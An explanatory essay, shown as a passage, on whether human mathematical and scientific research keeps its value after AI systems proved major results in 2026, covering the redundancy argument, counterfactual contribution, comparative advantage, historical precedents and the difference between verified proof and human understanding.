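# Whether human research stays meaningful when machines produce the results

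## The question, and what machines now do in research

Research is an attempt to establish something nobody yet knows, such as whether a conjecture is true or what a protein does. For most of its history, people did this work themselves and used machines as instruments. In 2026, AI systems began to settle questions that mathematicians had pursued for decades, and in one case since 1859. Mathematicians in particular have since had to ask whether human research keeps its value when machines can produce the results.

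Mathematicians were already discussing the question before the most famous results arrived. On 24 July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao gave the central lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's largest gathering. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, reports that Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" and told the audience to start by asking why they do mathematics at all.

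### The redundancy argument

The gloomiest answer to Tao's question is the redundancy argument. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human research is valuable for its results.
2. Machines produce those results better.
3. Therefore human research has lost its value.

Working mathematicians have come close to saying this. After an AI system solved a famous problem in September, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that he did not expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) includes the remark, along with a talk that Ken Ono gave in Berkeley two days after the announcement. Ono, who left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, told about 150 students, postdocs and professors that the profession they were entering might not exist, or might be very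 different from what they expected. Neither drew the whole conclusion. Aaronson granted only the second premise, since a person can have reasons to prove a theorem other than being needed.

Anyone who thinks human research still has value has to reject one of the premises or the step from them to the conclusion. The first premise could mean that results are one of the things that make research valuable, or that they are the only thing. Hardly anyone would deny the weaker claim, but the conclusion does not follow from it. People who defend research for the search itself, the achievement, the enjoyment or the judgement it trains reject the stronger claim.

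Others reject the second premise, saying that machines do not supply everything research was supposed to deliver. Yates (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, argues that mathematicians should rethink how they assess which questions and answers matter, and put people back at the centre of that judgement. If that is right, research has to deliver more than correct answers. Understanding can be grounds for rejecting either premise. Someone who counts it as one of the results will say that a machine has not delivered it merely by printing a proof, while someone who reserves the word "result" for the theorem will say that the first premise left understanding out. Credit poses a different problem, because scientists value recognition but receive it mostly for priority, meaning being first to a discovery. A machine that gets there first therefore takes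 away the credit along with the result.

One can also accept both premises and reject the conclusion, because a slower producer still adds something as long as the faster one leaves things undone. The useful measure is a person's counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happens with that person's work and what would have happened without it. When OpenAI gave about 4,000 open problems to one of its models in the autumn of 2026, the model returned results on 372 of them. A person who solves one of the other 3,600 or so still changes what is known, though how long that contribution lasts depends on how soon the next model would have solved the same problem.

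### Two distinctions

A thing has instrumental value because of what it leads to, and final value for its own sake. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, can have both. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 and made a few attempts at a proof, then stopped because a proof seemed unnecessary for what he was investigating (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). A proof had little instrumental value to him then, but it gained some later as mathematicians spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). A proof of the hypothesis removes the "if" from all of them. Yet most of the people who spent years on the problem did so because they wanted to know whether the hypothesis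 was true, rather than to complete other people's theorems.

Practical use is only one kind of instrumental value, and for pure mathematics it is often remote. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implication of any of OpenAI's 372 results. He still expected practical uses if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas well enough to build on them.

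The second distinction is between the process of inquiry and its result, which is the theorem, finding or theory it ends in. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been working on a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had completed such a proof. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard congratulated the company and pointed out that the model had followed an exposition from 1995, whereas his own project followed a more modern argument. Buzzard can no longer be the first to produce the main result, but that is a separate matter from whatever he was learning or building along the modern route.

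The distinction between process and result is separate from the distinction between instrumental and final value. A process can have instrumental value, as when a failed attempt trains the person who made it, and a result can have final value, if knowing how the primes behave is worth something in itself. So someone who cares about results may care about more than their usefulness.

### Three questions that people run together

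"Is human research still worth doing?" can mean at least three things. Suppose a doctoral student works on one problem for three years, and then a model solves it with a few hundred dollars of computing.

A funding agency will want to know whether society should have paid for those three years. That depends on what the student contributed that would not have been produced otherwise, on the cost, and on whatever else the public got, such as a trained mathematician. A second question is whether the work benefited the student, who may have gained skill and pleasure or may have ended up with a wasted thesis and no job. A third is whether a person's effort to find out why something is true is good in itself.

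The answers can differ. Many people admire mountaineering but would not want taxes to pay for it, and someone could think the same about proving theorems by hand. A government might also have good reason to fund work that no one enjoys. The redundancy argument applies most strongly to funding. Ono's warning in Berkeley concerned jobs, and therefore funding, while Tao's question was about motives and values. A mathematician who responds to Ono by describing the joy of the subject may be right about that joy without addressing the warning.

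### What a formal proof is

Much of what AI did in 2026 came with a formal proof, written in a language that lets a computer check every step. The language mathematicians use most for this is Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as both a programming language and a proof assistant. Its library, Mathlib, contains many definitions and theorems that people have already formalised.

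Lean keeps the statement of a theorem apart from its proof, and the two need different kinds of checking. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard shows a few lines of code that look like this theorem but let a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles because it is well formed, although a proof of it never could. Somebody therefore has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, which can be laborious when the definitions run to thousands of lines. This checking can also reveal gaps. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not include a statement of the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI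 had not claimed that it did.

Checking the proof is the mechanical part. In Lean, a small trusted program called the kernel must approve every proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that users should also export a proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, since a bug in one will probably not recur in the others. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs, both in the kernel and in the other checkers. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

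### What AI had done by December 2026

In mid-2025, AI models matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later they were settling research problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra with an equation short enough to fit in a tweet.

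The year's first result on one of the Millennium Prize Problems came on 8 September. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each problem in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, by developing a singularity, a point at which some quantity grows without limit, in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem. They took about 88 hours, and the formal proof took another 17, according to the OpenAI account that Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. A dispute over credit broke out the same day with Tristan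 Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force driving it.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the release within days in *On mass-produced math*. They found full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Three proofs had already been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which they call normal for mathematics at the frontier. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. Most of the results came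 from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

One paper in the release took much more computing than that. It concerned the zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros govern how the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all have real part exactly 1/2. The October paper proved that none has real part above 7/8. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x to the power 7/8. The hypothesis would lower the power to 1/2. For x = 10²⁴, ignoring smaller factors, the maximum error is about 10²¹ under the October theorem and 10¹² under the hypothesis.

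Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers spent the next day checking it, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified both the statement and the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the exported proof. Nobody has read the proof from end to end, and Alpöge estimates that a version for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages.

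These results differ in how much a person contributed. Alpöge guided the Riemann proof with what Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls "judicious and patient prompting". For most of the October papers, someone typed a prompt and waited. The October papers are the strongest support for the second premise.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Pagel counted solutions to problems on Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. These are famous problems, which AI companies have an obvious incentive to attack, so the count is weaker evidence about ordinary research. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up 78 of the 372 results in the October release,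 or 21%, which is evidence against the idea that machines are good only at finding them.

### Why the debate is mostly about mathematics

Most of the evidence and anguish comes from mathematics, partly for practical reasons. A computer can check a proof, so a company can show that its model is right without waiting years for expert review. Proofs also need no laboratory, so more computing leads fairly directly to more results. According to Howlett, AI companies also pursue mathematics because they believe that mastering a subject with "objective" truth will persuade investors that they are on the path to superintelligence.

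Mathematics is also cumulative, so the redundancy argument applies more strongly to it than to a game. Professional players of the board game Go lost to a machine in 2016 and went on playing one another. As djbinder points out, they can do that however strong the machines become, because Go is a contest between people. In mathematics, someone who proves a theorem that has already been proven does not add it to what is known.

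Unlike mathematics, experimental science needs observation to settle a question. On 25 November 2026 the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity, which he had developed over months of close work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Pagel includes it in her survey of the year. A computer could check that the theory's mathematics is consistent, but only observation can show whether it describes the universe, so it remains a candidate. The Navier–Stokes proof has a similar but less obvious limit, because it concerns the equations and does not establish what real water does in conditions where they may no longer describe it.

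Computing cannot remove the time that observation takes. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however quickly a machine came up with the drug. For now, the second premise is weaker in medicine or ecology than in number theory, at least for work done at a bench, in a clinic or in the field. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Howlett that mathematicians "may be the canary in the coal mine" for many other professions. Among scientists, that warning applies most directly to theorists, and to the time experimenters spend deriving, modelling and writing code.

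## Whether scientific results still depend on people

Sutherland's warning is convincing only if machines would soon have produced the results people are producing now. A person's counterfactual contribution to a single result is the value of having it sooner than it would otherwise have come. If someone finds at t₁ what others would have found at t₂, that contribution is V(t₁) − V(t₂), where V(t) is the value of having the result from time t onwards.

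If a treatment saves 1,000 lives a year from the day someone discovers it, a scientist who brings the discovery forward by ten years saves 10,000 people, and one who brings it forward by two weeks saves about 38. The two scientists may have been equally clever and worked equally hard, but the first contributed 260 times as much.

Theorems rarely provide value so steadily. Proving one ten years earlier may add nothing if nobody uses it for fifty years, or a great deal if a dozen other projects already need it. The date t₂, when someone else would have found the result, is also a guess, because other people stop looking once a result is out.

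### Scientists were replaceable before AI

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently (Merton, 1963, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*). Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, went further in 1961, hypothesizing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, even a discovery with one known author would have come from somebody else if that author had not made it. Henry Cavendish kept many of his discoveries to himself, and other scientists made them again after his death.

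If Merton was right, almost any scientist in history could have dropped out without changing what people know today. The redundancy argument would then imply that almost no scientist's results had any value, so it seems to prove too much. Merton knew a version of this argument, which he said had circulated for a couple of hundred years. It held that when several people made the same discovery, all but one were superfluous.

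He replied that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions. Historians see the people who made a discovery but usually cannot count those who tried and failed, so nobody knows how many people must try before success is likely. If a funding agency gives only one or two grants for a problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", a discovery that looked inevitable may not happen for a long time. Merton thought that other scientists would eventually have made even a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them.

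A replaceable person can still matter. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that ten people work on a problem and each has a 1% chance of solving it in any year. The expected wait is about ten years. Without one of them it is about eleven, so each person brings the result forward by a little over a year on average. If they are joined by a machine that would take a year on average by itself, the expected wait falls to about eleven months, and removing one person adds three days.

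So the redundancy argument proves too much if it means that a result is worthless whenever someone else would eventually have found it. That objection doesn't apply to the claim that a person contributes less the sooner someone else would have found the result, and AI makes this claim much stronger. In the example, AI means that the same person doing the same work brings the result forward by three days instead of a year.

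Merton also pointed out that scientists can overlook a published discovery until someone makes it again. Repeating a discovery helps to confirm it and gives people more chances to notice it. Lean now confirms many theorems, but new results have become harder to notice because a company can release hundreds of papers in one day. People may read one of those papers only because a mathematician reached the same result by another route.

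The German sociologist Max Weber described another way in which scientists are dispensable. In *Science as a Vocation*, Weber (1917) said that only a strict specialist could ever feel that he had accomplished something that would endure. But he also said that every scientific fulfilment raises new questions and "asks to be 'surpassed' and outdated" (quoted in Today in Science History). He called this the common fate of scientists and also their common goal, since nobody can do the work without hoping that others will get further.

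Weber's consolation still fits people whose work machines build on. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that everyone involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute agrees the solution built on an approach Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered a few years earlier. They have been surpassed in just the way Weber meant. A mathematician who proves in 2027 what a model proved in 2026 is in a different position, because people and machines that go further will probably build on the model's proof instead.

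### Comparative advantage

Even if machines become better than people at every part of research, people could still have useful work because of comparative advantage, an idea that the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Under this idea, a producer should take on the tasks for which it gives up least, even if another producer is faster at all of them. For example, if the two tasks are proving lemmas and writing expositions that people can read, people should take the one for which they give up less of the other than machines would.

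| | Lemmas in a week | or expositions in a week | Lemmas given up for each exposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose readers want ten expositions a week. The machine could write all ten in half a week and prove 50 lemmas in the other half. If the person writes one exposition, the machine writes the other nine and has time to prove 55 lemmas. The person therefore adds five lemmas to the total, but would have added only one by spending the week on lemmas.

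This depends on machine time being scarce. The person's exposition saved one-twentieth of a machine-week. If a machine-week costs $20,000, that is worth $1,000. If the price drops to $1,000, the same saving is worth $50, and a funder who had set aside $1,000 for the person's wages could rent the machine for another week and get 20 expositions. The person still has a comparative advantage in exposition but cannot live on what it pays. And once there is enough machine time to write every exposition anyone wants and work on every lemma anyone cares about, there is nothing useful left for the machine to do with the time the person saves.

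Working with people can also slow the machine down. If checking and correcting a person's exposition takes the machine more than a twentieth of a week, it would be quicker for the machine to write the exposition from scratch. Routine problem-solving may already be close to the point where people cannot compete on price. The computing for an average result in OpenAI's October release cost less than employing a postdoc for a week.

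But few mathematicians earn their living from theorems alone. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, attributes academic jobs partly to students who want to major in mathematics, but more to the courses that mathematicians teach for engineering, business and computer science. Mathematicians can teach these courses even if machines are better at proving theorems. But Avigad can easily imagine demand for these courses shrinking too, since students can already use AI to do the kind of homework they have set for decades.

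### Human computers and structural biologists

Until the 1940s, a computer was usually a person. Observatories, armies and aircraft laboratories employed people, many of them women, to do long calculations by hand or with desk calculators. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to compute the path of one artillery shell. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US Army unveiled in 1946, took about 30 seconds.

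Hand calculation largely disappeared as an occupation within a generation. Some of the human computers moved into programming, numerical analysis and checking machine output, all of which grew. The Army chose ENIAC's first six programmers from among the women who had been calculating firing tables. At the Langley laboratory in Virginia, Dorothy Vaughan, who had run a segregated group of Black women computers, learned the programming language Fortran and taught it to her colleagues. By 2023 the United States had about 1.7 million software developers. This growth was very good for the labour market, but it came decades later and mostly benefited other people. The well-known careers are also a poor guide to what happened to everyone else. Many of the wartime computers left paid work when the war ended, so it is hard to tell how many the machines displaced.

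Structural biologists had a similar shock in November 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures in a blind test with an accuracy close to that of experiments. Biologists often work out these three-dimensional shapes by firing X-rays at crystals or imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope, and a single structure could take years. By July 2022, AlphaFold's public database held more than 200 million predicted structures, while experimenters had deposited about 190,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, over half a century.

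Experimenters kept determining protein structures, adding about 14,000 to the archive in 2020 and slightly more in 2023. Finding the basic fold of an ordinary protein became much less valuable, and researchers turned more to large assemblies, proteins that change shape and how drugs bind to proteins. AlphaFold also made stalled experiments useful. Andrei Lupas's group in Tübingen had spent about ten years trying to turn its X-ray data on one protein into a structure, and managed it in half an hour with an AlphaFold prediction. The archive counts structures rather than jobs, so its figures cannot show whether laboratories hired fewer people than they otherwise would have.

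Both groups could move to other work because the machine did one task and left related ones to people. ENIAC could not write its own programs, and a drug company that has to be sure of a predicted structure still needs an experiment. Mathematicians have fewer tasks to move to, because a proof needs no experiment and the models that produce proofs can also write code and explanations.

Avigad describes a case that shows what work may remain for people. In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska began a project to formalise her proof that a certain arrangement of spheres in eight dimensions is the densest possible. Almost two years later the company Math Inc., which had been working in secret, finished the main theorem with its AI agent Gauss. Gauss relied on the plan and scaffolding that the project's volunteers had built. Avigad calls the formalisation by itself "close to worthless",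 since nobody had doubted the theorem, and says that the volunteers had wanted to understand the proof better and to build libraries for later projects. The machine's code was long and narrowly aimed at the one result, so much of the work towards those two goals remained. Whether people will do it depends on the same comparison of costs as before.

### The sum-product problem

Aaronson expects that if he ever proves another theorem, it will be for his own or other people's enjoyment or edification. An episode from May 2026 seems to be evidence against this.

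In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and came to believe that the number grows barely faster than n. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. The model used arrangements from number fields, which extend the set of fractions by adding irrational numbers such as √2. It let the degree of the field, roughly the number of independent numbers needed to build it, grow without limit.

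In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, explains why nobody had disproved the conjecture in 80 years. He says a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove what Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalise Erdős's construction to other number fields, and know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems could complete the disproof. The essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026) argues that an expert with this background who set out to find a counterexample would probably have succeeded. That is plausible, but there was no sign that such an expert was about to try, so it does little to reduce the machine's counterfactual contribution.

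A week later four people used the same kind of number field on a different problem, the sum-product conjecture. It concerns how many different sums and products can be formed from two members of a set A of numbers. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. The conjecture is that for large sets at least one of these counts must be close to |A|², the square of the size of A. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed arbitrarily large sets of real numbers for which both counts are at most |A|²⁻ᶜ, for a fixed c > 0. They roughly estimate c at 0.00000087, but any fixed positive c refutes the conjecture.

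*Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) explains the principle with an easier example. The set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 distinct sums and 25 distinct differences, so sums have only a slight advantage. But lists of d numbers, each drawn from this set, have 26ᵈ sums and 25ᵈ differences, so the advantage grows as a power of the number of lists. Number fields of large degree let mathematicians do something similar with addition and multiplication together, and still end up with ordinary real numbers.

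In the sum-product construction, every member of A is a unit multiplied by an algebraic integer. Algebraic integers are a number field's counterpart of whole numbers, and units are the ones whose reciprocals are also algebraic integers. The algebraic integers come from a small box, which limits the number of sums, and multiplying two of the chosen units gives few new ones, which limits the number of products. In a field of degree d, there are at most 2⁻ᵈ|A|² products. The size of A is roughly a constant to the power d, so 2⁻ᵈ is roughly a fixed power of |A|.

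The authors say that the unit distance result inspired them to revisit number fields of large degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on and took one short lemma from it, but the main ideas were theirs. Computational Complexity's *Humans Solve Erdos Problem!!* (2026) joked that the four had used "a thought-to-be-obsolete tool called thinking". Bloom wrote that he had not known much algebraic number theory a month earlier. He and Will Sawin had also helped simplify and improve OpenAI's proof, so they had already worked through it in detail.

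Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told a panel in July that he hoped this was the start of a golden age in which people learn new mathematics from what machines find (Quanta Magazine, *Live from ICM 2026*, 2026). The episode shows that people can absorb an idea from a machine and use it within days, but it doesn't show whether the result needed them.

Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, tested this by giving the theorem to a version of the model dated 23 April. This version predated the publication of both results, and Huang turned off web search, so the model could not have read the human proof or OpenAI's. It produced a correct proof in seven of eight runs, and in the eighth it pointed out a gap it had failed to close. Two of the seven proofs used no units and needed less number theory than the human one. According to Huang,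 Alpöge had already announced that an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos had proved the theorem on its own.

Huang's model had help that the four authors lacked, since its prompt stated that the theorem was true and that mathematicians had recently accepted a proof. Timothy Gowers, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The hint "look for a counterexample" would be a single bit, since the only alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers would count it as more when almost everyone believes the conjecture. Huang replies that the hint can be avoided by asking for a proof in one run and a disproof in another, which takes about twice the computation.

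Somebody still had to give the model the problem, but OpenAI's autumn run included thousands of open problems, and sum-product was famous enough to have been an obvious candidate. If t₂ is early October, the four authors brought the result forward by a little over four months. If Alpöge's agent would have found it without their paper, they brought it forward by much less. This favours Aaronson's view. People proved the result first, and their proof is good and readable, but a model already on sale could have done the same.

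The original question about whole numbers is harder for either to settle this way, because the counterexamples need fields of ever larger degree. On 26 October, Zhang, Zeng and Wang (2026) still treated the whole-number case as a conjecture in *Near-quadratic sum-product estimates in fixed number fields*. They proved the expected growth within any one number field for sets whose members each have few prime factors. They also tracked how their estimates depend on the field, and cited the counterexamples of Bloom and colleagues as the reason.

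## Why having a result is not the same as understanding it

Bloom and Sawin could reuse the idea in OpenAI's unit distance proof because they had worked through the proof until they understood it. Nobody has worked through most of the AI proofs of 2026 in this way. Volunteers checked the Riemann proof in November, so anyone can now know that the hypothesis is true, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "at the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

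Understanding a theorem means grasping why it is true well enough to explain it, apply it and see what would follow if things were different. If research is supposed to give people this understanding, a machine that supplies a correct proof has done only part of the work.

### Thurston's reply to Jaffe and Quinn

The best-known defence of this view came out of a dispute about rigour, long before machines could find proofs on their own. Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical mathematics*, worried that mathematicians were picking up loose habits from string theorists. They distinguished "theoretical" mathematics, meaning conjecture and intuition, from rigorous proof, and wanted room for both as long as mathematicians labelled speculation as such. They drew their warnings from history, citing a school of Italian geometers that collapsed after a generation of brilliant work on weak foundations.

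One of their examples was William Thurston, a Fields medallist who had changed how mathematicians think about three-dimensional spaces. They called his main result "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". So Thurston was defending his own work when he replied, which *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says readers often forget.

Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, asked how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics" and rejected the assumption that they make progress by proving theorems. He wrote that people new to computers often print out the first 10,000 primes, then discover that they wanted to understand something about primes rather than have a list of them.

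He also thought that people understand the same mathematics in very different ways. They can think of the derivative of a function as the slope of its graph, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or a rule that turns xⁿ into nxⁿ⁻¹. A formal definition covers all of these but hides most of the differences between them. A student who knows only the rule can calculate correctly without seeing why the derivative is zero at the top of a hill on the graph.

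Thurston drew his evidence from two episodes in his own career. As a young man he proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in the usual forbidding style. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought people stayed away because few could learn from the papers and there were too few theorems left for others to get credit for, not because the interesting questions had run out.

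When Thurston turned to three-dimensional spaces, he changed his approach. He sent his course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, explained the background at length and was slow to publish proofs. The field thrived, and other people found new proofs of his main theorem. He concluded that mathematicians had needed his ways of thinking more than his proof.

The two fields differed in other ways, and Thurston was judging his own career, so this is suggestive at best. But the foliations episode suggests that a rapid succession of correct theorems can leave a field with fewer people who understand it, which is an uncomfortable precedent for a company that releases hundreds of results in a day.

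Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about generalising from what satisfied him. The reception of Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem supports their caution, because it shows that experts can feel they understand a proof that does not yet work. Thurston had praised how quickly experts accepted the proof on the strength of its main ideas. Referees then found a gap that took about a year to repair, as Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*.

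Lean has since removed much of Jaffe and Quinn's worry about reliability. But they also valued proof because finding one often yields new insights, which people miss when a machine finds the proof instead.

### Whether one person can give another understanding

Philosophers say people learn by testimony when a reliable source tells them that something is true. Mathematicians rely on testimony constantly, since nobody has time to check every theorem they cite. Several philosophers have argued that testimony can give people knowledge but cannot, by itself, give them understanding.

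In *The Nature and Value of Knowledge* (2010), Duncan Pritchard imagines a child whose house has burned down. A parent tells the child that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child now knows why the house burned down, but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. The child could only guess whether the house would have burned with the electricity switched off.

The child seems to lack a set of abilities. Alison Hills lists them for moral questions in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). A person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give the explanation in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different. If that is right, a speaker cannot hand over understanding just by vouching for a claim, any more than a pianist can hand over the ability to play. Linda Zagzebski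 concludes in *On Epistemology* (2009) that the most a teacher can do is recreate the conditions in which a student may come to understand.

In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin argues that people understand a subject when they grasp how a whole body of ideas fits together, and that falsehoods can help them do so. Physicists, for example, explain how gases behave by pretending that molecules take up no room. On Elgin's view, adding verified truths to a database need not increase anyone's understanding.

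Critics think this makes understanding too private. Kenneth Boyd, in *Testifying Understanding* (2017), argues that some understanding is easy to pass on. An adult who is told that faulty wiring caused a fire understands at once. Federica Malfatti goes further in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019), arguing that a speaker who does not understand a theory can still bring hearers to understand it by reporting it well.

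Both critics seem right about their cases. But Boyd's adult understands quickly because she already knows about electricity and fire. How much a speaker can pass on depends on what the listener already knows. Thurston saw this when he lectured on his proof. He could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes that would take analysts an hour, and the reverse was true of other parts. There were also parts that nobody in the room could have grasped within an hour, because nobody yet had the background. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes understanding as something each reader has to remake, which is fair for hard proofs.

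Malfatti argues that a speaker can help other people understand something the speaker does not. If so, the question here is whether people can come to understand a model's proofs, regardless of whether the model understands them.

### The four-colour theorem

Proof used to have a special status. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say that mathematicians prize proofs because they give reasons that do not rest on testimony. In principle, a reader can work through a proof alone without having to trust anyone else.

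The four-colour theorem was the first famous test of that idea. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that one could shrink the map and turn any four-colouring of the smaller map into a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map must have a four-colouring, because the original was supposed to be the smallest exception, so the original must have one too, which is a contradiction. The computer took about 1,200 hours, and no person could have repeated its work by hand.

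Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, he said, a person could survey a proof, meaning read all of it and see that it works. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, then starts to settle others by saying that he has checked them, and the Martians accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same logical form, except that people have good evidence that computers are reliable. That evidence comes from physics and engineering, so he concluded that people know the four-colour theorem partly from experience, as they know facts in the natural sciences.

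Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people check a proof, and that a new way of checking does not change what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that mathematicians had always relied on calculations and judged from experience how far to trust whoever did them. Someone who adds a long column of figures twice to be safe is making the same kind of judgment.

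These replies deal well with Tymoczko's claim about the concept of proof, but they don't address understanding. Thurston thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof showed that people also wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. Later events support him. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005, which should have satisfied anyone worried only about correctness, yet *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) points out that people are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours suffice.

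Mathematicians may never find an explanation for the four-colour theorem. Some theorems may be true only because many separate cases happen to work out, which would leave little to understand beyond the list of cases. Nobody knows whether the four-colour theorem is like that. If many of the new AI theorems are, mathematicians who look for an explanation of each will be looking for something that doesn't exist.

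### Reading the Unique Games proof

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each of many variables takes one of k values and each constraint links two variables. A constraint is "unique" if choosing a value for one variable leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by guessing a value for one variable, following the constraints to the linked variables, and trying another value if the guess leads to a contradiction.

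The difficulty begins when a few constraints have to fail. The conjecture is that, for any small numbers ε and δ, if k is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can hold together from puzzles in which at most a fraction δ can. NP-hard means that a fast method for this task would give fast methods for a huge family of problems that most experts believe have none.

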